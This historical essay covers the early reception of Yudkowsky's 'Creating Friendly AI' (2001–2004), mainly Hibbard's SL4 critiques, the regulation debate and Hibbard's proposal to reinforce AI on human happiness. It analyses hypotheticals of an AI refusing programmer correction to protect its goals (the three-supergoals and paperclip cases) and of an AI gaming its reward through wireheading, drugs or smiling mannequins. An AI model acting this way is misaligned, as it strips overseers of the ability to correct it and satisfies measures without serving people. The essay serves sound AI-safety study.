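# Early Reception and Criticism of Yudkowsky's "Creating Friendly AI", 2001–2004

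## "Creating Friendly AI" and its first readers

*Creating Friendly AI*, or CFAI, is a nearly book-length treatise on how to design an artificial intelligence that stays benevolent while it rewrites itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it at 21 for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He released the finished version in June 2001 and intended it as background to the SIAI Guidelines, a short list of recommendations for people building AI.

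Most of the early reaction to "Creating Friendly AI" survives in mailing-list archives and short essays. The two main critics, Ben Goertzel and Bill Hibbard, objected to different parts of it. Goertzel doubted that a goal of Friendliness would last in a mind that keeps changing itself. Hibbard wanted AI to learn from human happiness, under government regulation. Both objections are hard to understand without knowing the design Yudkowsky proposed.

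### The design

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called an AI Friendly if it benefits humans and does not harm them. He wanted this to hold for any AI able to make plans in the real world, including one far more intelligent than its makers.

The scenario in "Creating Friendly AI" starts with a seed AI, a program built to improve its own design repeatedly. Its rise from roughly human intelligence to something far greater is called the takeoff. A soft takeoff lasts months or years, while a hard takeoff happens within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he also had an engineering reason to plan for one. The builder of a toll bridge assumes half the expected traffic when forecasting revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, mostly fifteen-ton trucks, when choosing the girders. For Friendliness, the equivalent of the trucks was an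 AI that had its own advanced nanotechnology and that nobody could switch off, so the first version could not contain an unrecoverable mistake. Much of the design follows from planning for this case, and readers who expected a soft takeoff had less reason to want such a design.

The goal system is based on a distinction between supergoals, which the AI pursues for their own sake, and subgoals, which it pursues only because they serve something else. An event gets its desirability from the outcomes it is predicted to lead to. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an outcome has a desirability of 14.81 and an event has an 83% chance of leading to it, so the event's desirability is 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If the prediction turns out to be wrong, the event loses that desirability at once.

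In "Creating Friendly AI", Friendliness is the only supergoal. Other goals have value only if they lead to Friendliness, so they cannot compete with it. Self-improvement is worth pursuing because a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, and the AI's survival also matters only as a means to Friendliness. Yudkowsky warned programmers against making self-improvement a supergoal just because they wanted the AI to spend time on it. He advised them to work out why they wanted this and give the AI that reason.

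The obvious remaining problem is that the programmers may get the supergoal wrong. For example, a programmer might want to delete the third of an AI's three supergoals. The AI predicts that its future self will work for all three goals if it refuses the change, but for only two if it agrees. Agreeing is worse by its current goals, so it refuses, and the programmer's mistake becomes permanent.

Yudkowsky's remedy, which he called external reference semantics, was to have the AI treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, much as a person holds beliefs about a distant object. What the programmers tell the AI is then evidence about that hypothesis. In his numerical example, the AI thinks it 90% likely that some action X is Friendly. It also believes that programmers will usually speak up about an unFriendly action and almost never condemn a Friendly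 one. Of 100,000 possible worlds, there are 9,000 in which X is unFriendly and the programmer says so, and 9 in which X is Friendly and the programmer condemns it by mistake. When the AI reads "X is unFriendly", it can discard every other world, and the probability that X is unFriendly rises from 10% to 9,000/(9,000 + 9), or about 99.9%.

The same uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has only an 81% chance of being what the programmers intended. If the AI cut off the programmers, it would lose its best way to improve those odds.

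Yudkowsky said that attaching probabilities to goals does not achieve this by itself. If a goal's probability rises whenever someone types approval, it may only be a measure of the goal's strength, and the AI may end up pursuing whatever raises the number instead of the success it is supposed to indicate. He called this wireheading, after science-fiction stories about people who run electrodes into their own pleasure centres.

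The worry applies directly to reinforcement learning, which Hibbard would use as the basis of his alternative. A reinforcement learner tries out behaviours, receives rewards or punishments, and repeats what earned reward. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) described a mind as mainly a set of interacting reinforcement learning processes, each with a value that motivates the learning. One difficulty is temporal credit assignment, which means working out which action caused a reward that may arrive long afterwards. CFAI treats a programmer's approval as fallible evidence about a goal, whereas a plain reinforcement learner has no further goal that the reward could misrepresent.

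The third part of the design deals with deeper mistakes. The programmers might have got the whole architecture wrong, or they might be deluded or lying. Further statements from them cannot settle the matter, since those would be equally suspect. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to judge the causes that had shaped its goals, an approach he called causal validity semantics. He gives the example of a typist who means to write "friendly" and finds a stray q after the r. Without a particular reason to prefer "frqendly", the typist corrects it. A bit flipped by radiation is the same kind of error, as is a design that fails to do what its designer pictured. The AI should trace and undo such errors, so that it becomes what its makers would have built had nothing gone wrong.

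This rests on the rule that "effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." The rule is meant to stop an AI from deciding that humans are fundamentally mistaken about its purpose and setting off on its own. Because the AI got its purpose from those humans, that conclusion would discredit its own goals too. Yudkowsky admitted that the rule has a flaw. The chain of causes eventually reaches chemistry, where nothing is valid or invalid, so applying the rule that strictly would eliminate every goal and then the rule itself. He proposed instead that the AI judge each of its parts by the current standards of the whole. He had reached this conclusion only around April 2001, the month he first circulated the text, and called it very tentative.

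"Creating Friendly AI" uses a series of imagined conversations to show what each part of its design is for. In them, a programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and the AI takes this as an order to turn the universe into copies of him. An AI with fixed goals goes ahead. One whose overriding goal is to satisfy the programmer offers to rewire his brain so that he is as satisfied as possible. One with causal validity accepts his correction, but only after it has converted the Midwest. Only the last version, which also has better external reference, some ethical injunctions and practice on simulated mistakes, asks what he meant before acting.

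### Release, endorsements and the press

Yudkowsky set out in September 2000 to add a small section to an earlier paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, but eight months later the section was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper. In *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced on 18 April 2001 that a draft of *Creating Friendly AI* was "open for commentary" and asked readers to check its list of frequently asked questions before sending their own. The Foresight Institute, chaired by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, passed on the news in Yudkowsky's words. In *Friendly AI now open for commentary*, Yudkowsky called the draft the first specific proposal for an architecture that would produce a benevolent AI. Version 1.0 followed on 15 June, together with the SIAI Guidelines.

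"Creating Friendly AI" opened with two endorsements. Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Drexler wrote that the institute had made a start on one of the "greatest remaining blank spots" in what people could foresee of the human future. Goertzel was praising the writing and Drexler the choice of subject, but neither vouched for the design.

Goertzel was the chief technology officer of Webmind, a company with its own AI design, and the author of *The Structure of Intelligence*. He and Yudkowsky already knew each other's views from SL4, the mailing list where much of the argument about Friendly AI took place. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a moderated list for advanced topics, where newcomers could not expect others to go over the basics. In a message of October 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) reported that Goertzel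 expected an AI to grow in intelligence slowly and to keep working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to change Goertzel's mind, or at least to get him to agree that designing for the faster case made sense. Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted his objections, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), to SL4 and to a second list on general AI on 9 May 2003.

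The same message of October 2000 contains an early sign of how Yudkowsky responded to readers who did not follow him. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had heard him speak on Friendly AI at a Foresight meeting. Minsky worried that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, a famous problem about prime numbers, might wipe out humanity to prevent interference. Yudkowsky regarded this as a beginner's problem, a subgoal overriding a supergoal, and wrote that he had given up on Minsky "unless something new pops up". The message gives only his side of the encounter.

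The wider press noticed the draft within a day. McCullagh (2001), in *Making HAL Your Pal*, a Wired News article of 19 April, profiled Yudkowsky at length, covering his age, test scores, lack of formal schooling, and belief that the Singularity, the supposed point at which technology accelerates so sharply that nobody can predict what follows, might come tomorrow. McCullagh also asked AI researchers about the draft. A well-known one, whom he did not name, answered, "Worthless speculation. Call me when you have running code." Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, said the obstacles to building anything reasonably intelligent were so enormous that making it friendly would be easy by comparison.

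The demand for code had some merit, because Yudkowsky had told McCullagh that the institute had something "pretty near the code level" which any fairly advanced AI project could readily implement. The institute had no code. Halevy's argument is more interesting, and CFAI partly supports it. Yudkowsky argued in CFAI that teaching an AI what Friendliness involves is probably harder than making it want to learn, but that anyone able to build a dangerously intelligent AI would already have solved the general problem of learning. Halevy did not address how to make an AI want to learn Friendliness. A brilliant learner with the wrong supergoal has a reason to keep it, as in the case of the three supergoals, and more intelligence only makes it better at doing so.

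Yudkowsky answered McCullagh by email the same day, and McCullagh published an excerpt on his own mailing list. In *More on Singularity and group releases Friendly AI guidelines*, Yudkowsky (2001) said he liked the headline but that the article had too much about him and nothing on what the treatise proposed. He wrote that a mention of probabilistic supergoals, or of the idea that Friendliness is something the AI wants rather than something imposed on it, might have made someone trained in cognitive science curious. He was exasperated by the criticism that there was no code. The institute had said openly that it had none and was begging for the money to start writing some, he replied, and he asked how else people were to judge whether it deserved funding. He added that a distinguished scientist's hostility neither proves nor disproves a controversial theory, and that readers have to look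 at the content.

He was right about the article, in which McCullagh compared Friendly AI with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and left out the goal architecture. But some people who knew more than the article reported were also sceptical. On the Extropians list, a forum for transhumanists, Eugene Leitl sided with the anonymous researcher that same day. So did Adrian Tymes (2001), who had once offered to help program part of Yudkowsky's plan and been told to wait. Yudkowsky (2001) replied that work on the programming language could not start without at least one full-time person to run it, and that he had been too busy writing "Friendly AI".

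Ten months later, Yudkowsky complained that even people who discussed the subject for pleasure had not absorbed the treatise. In February 2002, John Clark argued on the Extropians list that any self-improving AI must have a feeling of good and bad, like pleasure and pain, hardwired at the lowest level, and would find questions of its own survival far from boring. Yudkowsky (2002) asked why the discussion showed "no traces at all of Friendly AI concepts". He complained that nobody was separating supergoals from subgoals, or the goal system from the outside things it referred to, and that people were asking the same questions as in 1999. This is an author's complaint about one thread, but Clark's message supports it, since the place of survival among an AI's goals is one of the first topics in CFAI. The treatise's length cannot have helped, as version 1.0 ran to 909 kilobytes of text.

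### Machine ethics

Academic writers took up very little of CFAI. The clearest early case is *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that a superintelligence's "top goal should be friendliness". A note to that sentence in the slightly revised version on his website cites CFAI. Bostrom also used the word "supergoal".

Bostrom then argued, without citing CFAI at this point, that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly. If its top goal is X, it will not replace that goal with Y when it expects the change to make X less likely. This is the same reasoning as that of the three supergoals. Bostrom found it reassuring, but Yudkowsky saw it as the main obstacle to repairing a mistake, because it protects a slightly wrong version of friendliness as firmly as the right one. Bostrom did recognize the danger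 in the extreme case, and imagined an AI bent on making paperclips that resists every attempt to alter its goal. He also suggested that a superintelligence could help its makers work out what they had meant by a request, an idea similar to external reference. But he did not discuss goals held as probabilities, or causal validity.

The other traces in academic work come from after 2004. In 2005 the AAAI, the American association of AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics, the study of how to make machines with some autonomy act well. The report from AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers, on subjects such as Asimov's laws, utilitarian robots and the logic of obligation. None of the titles mentions Friendly AI, though the papers may still cite it. Hibbard, in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, complained that all but one of the papers about implementation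 relied on logic, and that the symposium had neglected both reinforcement learning and the social effects of intelligent machines. He was hardly neutral, as the organisers had rejected his paper and offered him a poster instead. Still, his account suggests that CFAI's critics did little better at the symposium than CFAI did.

*Moral Machines* (2009), by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, surveyed machine ethics. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes top-down approaches, which program an ethical theory into the machine, bottom-up approaches, which use learning or artificial evolution, and hybrids of the two. Yudkowsky's central problem, whether a self-modifying AI would accept corrections to its goals, applies to all three. In a later passage, reproduced in the LessWrong forum post *Allen Wallach on Friendly AI*, Wallach and Allen described machine ethics and Friendly AI as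 separate communities with different expectations, and acknowledged that critics had faulted their book for giving Friendly AI too little attention.

Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*, said he was sceptical about the Singularity and attributed to its more optimistic believers the view that superhuman machines "will be essentially friendly". CFAI, by contrast, argues that somebody has to build the friendliness in. When Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety Engineering for AGI*, listed Friendly AI among about a dozen proposals for ethical machines, they cited a 2008 work by Yudkowsky rather than CFAI. SIAI seems to have neglected the academic work in turn. A commenter on *A Brief Overview of Machine Ethics*, another forum post, complained that SIAI was not engaging with the academic proposals at all and was "just talking a different language".

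One academic abstract, *Robot Ethics: Why "Friendly AI" Won't Work* by Blake, Stahl and Fairweather (2007 or later), criticizes CFAI by name. It starts from the premise that values come from a being's nature. Blake, Stahl and Fairweather argue that an AI able to change its own programming may pursue some of its goals by altering others. If its nature is alien to ours, an inserted directive such as "feel sympathetic towards humanity" will conflict with its other goals and be among the first it discards. They would rather build artificial agents with a nature like our own, social beings whom we treat as equals.

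This objection to CFAI is missing a step. The conflict requires the AI's "nature" to have its own goals that could override Friendliness, but in Yudkowsky's design every other goal gets its value from Friendliness. Blake and colleagues would have to show that independent goals arise anyway, through faulty programming or self-modification, and that the AI would act on them over Friendliness. Their abstract contains no such argument, and it doesn't mention external reference or causal validity, the parts of CFAI meant to catch that kind of fault.

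## Hibbard's 2003 critique: undefined terms and government regulation

In his critique of 9 May 2003, Hibbard made four objections to the SIAI Guidelines and CFAI. He said that SIAI ignored politics, that it left key words undefined, that only a superintelligence could work out what Friendliness meant, and that CFAI used an insufficient model of intelligence. Yudkowsky replied point by point on 10 May, and Hibbard answered on 11 May. Other SL4 members joined in, and the argument continued until the end of the month.

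### Who would set the values

Hibbard believed that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers rather than $5,000 ones, and would have their owners' values, which were profit for a corporation and political and military power for a government. Individual researchers might make the breakthroughs, and many would mean well, but their ideas would be public, for sale or open to seizure by governments. He thought only a strong public movement, working through elected government and a regulatory agency, could make the owners protect everyone else. He noted that SL4 members had already objected to regulation when they discussed testimony before a committee of Congressman Brad Sherman.

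To show that SIAI had missed this, Hibbard quoted two sentences from CFAI's section on regulation (4.2.1 in the version he used, 6.2.1 in the later PDF). In one, Yudkowsky expected any regulations that Congress adopted to be "completely unworkable". In the other, he relied on the most advanced projects having "the brightest AI researchers", who would be most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard quoted both accurately, but he took the second as trust in the good intentions of individuals, when Yudkowsky was counting on their competence.

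Hibbard also left out the reasons Yudkowsky gave between those two sentences. Yudkowsky thought legislators would favor whatever sounded most absolute, such as laws an AI could never override, and would see features like external reference as loopholes. He argued that a review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it would impose its ideas on all the others. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since an inspector could perhaps confirm that a project used causal validity semantics, but not that its programmers had avoided rationalizing in what they told the AI. Yudkowsky compared this to a law requiring modular code, under which programmers who didn't understand modularity would write code that only looked modular.

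None of these reasons covers an owner who understands Friendliness but prefers profit. In his reply, Yudkowsky said there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone able to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it a set that represented humanity, and he found it hard to believe that a person with that much understanding would use it for something "so small and mean". People without that understanding would not get the AI they wanted, so they would only be fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". His claim about incompetent builders holds whatever their motives are, but his claim about competent ones is a guess about their character that Hibbard had no reason to accept.

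Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's politics came from a different model of AI. He listed and rejected six assumptions that he believed lay behind it. Hibbard went through the list the next day.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | Disowned "short-term": intelligence includes understanding long-term effects |
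| An AI's power depends on computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory | Mostly accepted: efficient algorithms matter too, but powerful organizations will have them |
| There is no seed AI, no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | Disowned: "Where did this come from?" |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem | Disowned "easy": he had never said so |
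| Government workers can tell from a design whether an AI is safe | Defended: the public expects this of nuclear regulators, though it would not be simple |
| Officials can understand the choices of values on which owners and the public conflict, and these matter more than the owners' greater competence | Defended the conflict: AIs built for profit or military victory could do great harm to others |

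His denial of the third assumption was only partly fair. Two weeks later, Hibbard wrote that he expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, so Yudkowsky was right that Hibbard did not foresee a hard takeoff.

### The missing definitions

Hibbard's second objection was that the Guidelines' recommendations on how an AI learns its own supergoal depend on terms such as "valid", "good", "mistaken" and "programmers' intentions". He found no rigorous standards for these terms in the longer SIAI documents. He argued that the programmers or the AI would therefore have to supply the meanings, and that a wealthy organization could pick the ones that suited it.

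Yudkowsky acknowledged in reply that "CFAI is confessedly incomplete." He said a working theory would have to be described entirely in terms of things that physically exist, the sensory information available to the AI, and the computations it can perform. He agreed that the lack of a full specification was alarming and said he was working on it. But he did not accept that better definitions would restrain anyone. He said the Guidelines were for people who wanted to follow them, and he saw no chance of enforcing Friendly AI on someone who opposed it. He feared a builder who got the definitions wrong by accident.

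Hibbard's third objection was to CFAI's full definition of Friendliness, in section 5.6.3 of the PDF (Hibbard's 3.4.4), which is more ambitious than the simpler one about benefiting humans. In the full definition, Yudkowsky divided a person into three layers. The "panhuman" layer holds the complex adaptations that practically everyone shares. The "gaussian" layer holds traits that vary in strength along a bell curve, such as the intensity of an emotion. The "personality" layer holds beliefs and other things particular to one person. Under this definition, a Friendly AI should ultimately base its morality on the first two layers, so that its morality doesn't depend on its programmers' personalities.

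To reach a single standard, Yudkowsky imagined laying the preferences of all humans on top of one another. Selfish preferences mostly cancel out, because each is centred on a different person. Altruistic ones point the same way and reinforce each other, like the light in a laser. He gave the example of two children with a candy bar, where one wants all of it and the other wants to split it evenly. Giving the first child three-quarters would not be a fair compromise, because the even split was already fair. If 95% of humanity agrees on that, the 5% who each want the whole solar system don't change the result. He called the outcome "normative altruism". The agreement only had to be close enough that what any individual could gain or lose from the remaining differences would be tiny compared with what everyone gained.

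Hibbard pointed out that an AI would have to know most humans well enough to separate their minds into these layers. That would take superintelligence, which the AI could reach only after much learning, and CFAI left the values guiding that learning to the programmers. This reading is fair but omits that CFAI also tells programmers to start the AI off with "volitional Friendliness", roughly doing what people ask and relieving involuntary suffering, until it arrives at the final version. But someone would have to define those terms for a young AI too, so the interim policy doesn't remove the problem.

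Yudkowsky did not mention the interim policy in his reply. He said that a young Friendly AI should not be meddling in the real world at all, but that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps with a veto of its own. He conceded that the theory would be unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. Hibbard agreed that a young AI should have limited access to the world, but noted that an AI meant to learn what all humans have in common would need access to many of them.

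The fourth objection produced the least useful exchange. Bayesian reasoning means revising probabilities in light of evidence, as the AI in CFAI does with its programmers' statements. Hibbard called this necessary for intelligence but insufficient, because reasoning has to be grounded in sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky took him to be proposing non-Bayesian reasoning and compared that to a perpetual motion machine. He said that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning and pointed to a section of CFAI that derives it. Hibbard answered that he had never said "non-Bayesian", and that the section described a Bayesian mechanism for reinforcement without showing that reinforcement comes from Bayesian reasoning. He added that brains evolved learning first and later evolved reasoning to solve the credit assignment problem. But an engineer can't infer from that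 order which ability to build on.

Hibbard clarified that he had meant that SIAI had put parts of a theory of intelligence into its theory of friendliness. He gave the example of causal validity, arguing that any sufficiently intelligent mind would model and judge the events that created it, whether or not it was designed to. He was probably right about the modelling, but intelligence alone is less likely to ensure sound judgment, since an AI with a mistaken supergoal would judge those events by that same supergoal.

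### Where an AI's values come from

By 11 May, Hibbard was arguing that the way to make an AI safe was to choose its basic values, and that its thinking only had to be accurate. For those values he proposed simple measures of human happiness. On 14 May, list member Durant Schoon defended Yudkowsky's approach. He argued that an AI that understands why it has its values can rebuild them if they are corrupted, whereas values "carved in stone by a programmer" offer no such protection. He added that a seed AI will eventually design its own successors and choose their values, so it needs to be good at choosing values. He asked Hibbard why simple values should develop into good complex ones, and do so for the right reasons.

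Hibbard replied two days later that "values can only be derived from other values". He argued that Schoon was judging values when he wrote of "right reasons", or of an AI knowing why its values were good, and that any such judgement needs a base value. Hibbard thought SIAI had left this base value ambiguous because it was so afraid of getting it wrong, and that powerful people would exploit the ambiguity.

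CFAI largely supports Hibbard's logic. Yudkowsky wrote there that he would have liked an argument that could persuade a mind with no preferences, "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock". He did not have one, so his AI starts with some values and uses them to examine the rest. Schoon's AI could do the same and still repair a good deal of damage, but it would need a starting point, which CFAI had not specified precisely. However, a precise starting point can still be wrong, and Hibbard's reply gave the AI no way to discover such an error.

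### Takeoff speed and a draft law

Eugene Leitl, one of the sceptics on the Extropians list, had already argued for slowing AI down in April 2001. He told Yudkowsky that he didn't care what AIs wanted if they were powerful, grew exponentially and had their own agendas. He said even a modest chance of catastrophe made building them a "monumentally bad idea", and asked people to "hold the horses until we're ready".

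Yudkowsky answered that nobody could eliminate such risks entirely, and that people who couldn't tolerate them would make bad choices. A policy with a 1% chance of removing all the risk and a 99% chance of leaving a 60% risk has an overall risk of 59.4% (0.99 × 60%), which is far worse than accepting a 20% risk. He thought this mistake was behind relinquishment, the computer scientist Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. If the attempt failed, rogue groups might build AI in secret.

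The numbers were only an illustration, and the conclusion depends heavily on the 1%. With the same 60% and 20%, holding off becomes the safer policy once its chance of success passes two-thirds. Leitl agreed with Joy about the danger but asked for a delay, which is easier to achieve than permanent abstention. Yudkowsky also had an argument against delay. He had written in CFAI that growing computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness easier, so waiting narrows the margin. He told Leitl to explain in equal detail why slowing down would reduce the risk.

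Hibbard did not want to ban AI either. He thought people would want its benefits too much, and that a ban would work only if technological progress stopped worldwide. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over regulation, and on 23 May 2003 Goertzel suggested that their disagreement was about the speed of takeoff. He said a soft takeoff would leave time for the government oversight and careful peer review that Hibbard was exploring, while much of what SIAI said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

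The diagnosis fits both men fairly well. Yudkowsky had already written that if AI could not improve itself rapidly, he might "write it off as ordinary politics". Hibbard, replying to Goertzel on 26 May, accepted that regulation would come too late if the singularity arrived before the public could react, but he didn't expect that to happen. He thought real intelligence was probably decades away because no current research was making progress on connecting symbols to sensory experience, and that even a very intelligent machine would need long experience to develop good judgement. In his view, regulation could wait until machines showed real intelligence and would be counterproductive before then.

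Besides disagreeing with Hibbard about takeoff speed, Yudkowsky doubted that officials could recognize a safe design, however long they had. Hibbard answered that governments employ very smart people, as the Manhattan Project had shown, and that designers would have to prove their designs safe. He addressed the worry that outlaw projects would overtake law-abiding ones by arguing that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could draw on enormous budgets. He admitted that countries without regulation were "a disturbing problem", and could only hope that the world would be more cooperative by then.

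On the same day, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity. He said no previous advocate of regulation had managed to do so. Hibbard produced a draft on 29 May, noting that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement. It would require any machine that learns and can perform at least N operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. He guessed that N should be about 10^15. The draft defined a learning machine as one whose responses to inputs change over time, which would exclude most weather models. Harmless learning systems above the limit could apply for exemptions.

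The strict version of Hibbard's enforcement plan would reserve such machines for a government project with several competing designs. Police would cultivate informers among AI designers. Chips with more than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the limit would detect when someone had linked them into a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could allow only inspected computing centres to buy them. Treaties and an international inspectorate, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, would cover other countries. In the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams. Hibbard also listed ways the plan could fail, such as someone reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit.

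Yudkowsky objected the same day that an AI could satisfy this rule with counterfeit happiness. He added that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's own design. Hibbard replied that banning reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence". The draft answered the challenge better on enforcement than on safety. Inspectors could count chips and find large computing centres, but if Yudkowsky was right about counterfeit happiness, they would be enforcing a dangerous design. Hibbard could, however, have kept the controls on computing power without the happiness requirement.

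In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that there is "no divine right of democracy". He argued that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that Hibbard's proposal was an example of the fatal errors that would result. Samantha Atkins had gone further a week earlier, writing that most Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map, and that "the masses" did not deserve Hibbard's faith. Hibbard later cited messages from both as evidence of contempt for ordinary people, which reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s. The charge fits Atkins better than Yudkowsky, who was complaining about what legislators could understand.

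### What changed

A year later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) updated Friendly AI's definition of Friendliness with a new theory, also known as Collective Volition. As Hibbard understood it, a powerful process without a mind of its own would predict what humanity would collectively want. If there was a single answer, it would become the goal of a superintelligence.

In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the theory an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken". He thought his other three objections still stood: SIAI advised people to ignore politics, had no values to guide the system's early development, and treated prediction as part of friendliness, when he considered it the essence of intelligence. He also doubted that the predictions would converge on one answer. If SIAI did build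 the first true AI, he expected the US government to take over the project, and he cited its suppression of a Wisconsin professor's encryption device in the 1970s. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (May 2006), Hibbard asked whether SIAI meant to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked how anyone would enforce SIAI's design without governments.

Yudkowsky has since reversed his position on government action. His 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* calls for a law against further escalation of AI capabilities, backed by an international treaty. The specialized chips that run large AIs would go into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision, and if diplomacy failed, the signatories would destroy a rogue datacentre with conventional weapons. He writes that politicians have sometimes turned out "a lot more sensible"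 than libertarian literature had led him to expect. Brad Sherman is one politician now paying attention. He held up a copy of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress in January 2026, according to a first-anniversary post of the same name (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026).

Yudkowsky has reversed his position on both sentences that Hibbard quoted in 2003. He no longer relies on the leading projects to handle the danger, and he describes the founders of AI companies as people selected for being "blind to difficulties". In CFAI he had challenged anyone who wanted a worldwide halt to computing to get rid of nuclear weapons first, as a test case. In the 2026 essay he cites the treaties against nuclear proliferation as a precedent. His proposal for supervised chips resembles the strict version of Hibbard's enforcement plan, but he wants the law to stop AI development, whereas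 Hibbard wanted it to dictate what AI would value.

That puts him closer to Leitl. He now expects continued development to end in human extinction, so the 20% risk he gave in 2001 for going ahead would be close to 100%. Holding off would be safer, even with a 59.4% risk.

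## Hibbard's alternative: reinforcement by human happiness

Hibbard proposed the happiness requirement two years before he included it in his draft law. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for *Computer Graphics* summarizing a book he was writing, Hibbard (2001) argued that machines should learn how to behave from human happiness. One draft, Hibbard's *Götterdämmerung* (2001), is dated 7 April, eleven days before Yudkowsky announced the draft of CFAI, so the proposal did not begin as a reply to CFAI. The book came out in 2002 as *Super-Intelligent Machines*.

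### How the proposal works

Hibbard thought Asimov's laws of robotics were ambiguous and needed someone to judge how they applied, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines good motives instead of rules, and chose unconditional love for all humans.

Engineers would start with fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. In the law he drafted to answer Yudkowsky, Hibbard specified supervised learning, in which a machine learns from examples people have labelled. He wanted experts in human behaviour to do the training. The engineers would then build the recognizer into a more intelligent machine as its source of reward. This machine would get positive reinforcement for its actions when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy.

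Hibbard proposed solving the temporal credit assignment problem with a simulation model, an internal model of the world that the machine uses to trace causes and predict results. His 2004 conference paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* compared this to how chess players learn. Their plans include an account of what causes what, so after a loss they can tell which part of the plan caused it. The machine improves its model through a separate internal reward for accurate predictions. It can then judge a behaviour by the happiness likely to result later, as well as by the faces it sees now.

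A setting in the learning algorithm determines how much future happiness counts. Suppose a drug gives someone 10 units of happiness this year and 2 units of unhappiness in each of the next 20 years. If the weight halves every year, the total is about 10 − 2 = 8, and the machine supplies the drug. If all years count equally, the total is 10 − 40 = −30, and it doesn't. For this reason, Hibbard wanted powerful machines to weight the long term heavily.

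Hibbard also saw that a careless measure of happiness could lead a machine to kill people. If it maximized average happiness, for example, the deaths of unhappy people could raise the average. He wanted the machine to value people as a mother values her children, caring about each one and putting her energy where they need it. He ruled out giving the machine any values that served its own interest. In May 2003, he added that the teachers of young AIs should be well-adjusted people who had passed the kind of screening used for those who control major weapons.

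Yudkowsky had read the book online by December 2002, when he and Hibbard first argued about it on SL4. Yudkowsky thought a reinforcement learner able to modify itself would freeze its goals. He also questioned human happiness as the goal, asking, "What if someone has goals beyond happiness?" His own best guess was that "good" meant people getting what they want. He accepted that this could be wrong too, and asked how Hibbard's design would recover from a philosophical error by its programmers.

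### Drugs and mannequins

Yudkowsky made his best-known objection on 29 May 2003, in reply to the draft law. He wrote that a drug he called euphoride would satisfy the happiness rule, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work as long as the AI was unable to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the resulting fight.

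Hibbard replied the next day that a "tight stimulus-response loop" of this kind had nothing to do with intelligence. An intelligent mind, he argued, would learn that people are happy when they have a loving family, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappy when they are lonely, hungry or addicted to drugs. He compared it to a baby, who at first loves its mother for simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a rich set of values as the baby learns more about her. Hibbard said he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording".

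Suppose an AI scores possible futures by the number of smiles its recognizer would count at any moment. One future contains 10 billion thriving people who each smile half the time, and another contains 5 quintillion mannequins that always smile.

| Scoring rule | People | Mannequins |
|---|---|---|
| Total smiles, if the recognizer accepts mannequins | 5 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^18 |
| Average smiles per "person", if it accepts them | 0.5 | 1 |
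| Total smiles, if it rejects them | 5 × 10^9 | 0 |

Yudkowsky expected the recognizer to accept the mannequins as happy people, in which case they would score a billion times higher than real people. Hibbard later suggested averaging, so that an AI would gain nothing by adding people. This narrows the gap, but the mannequins still score higher. A better simulation model doesn't help either, because the AI would be right to predict that result. Hibbard expected any truly intelligent AI to know that a mannequin isn't a happy person. If its recognizer rejects the mannequins, they score zero and real people score 5 billion.

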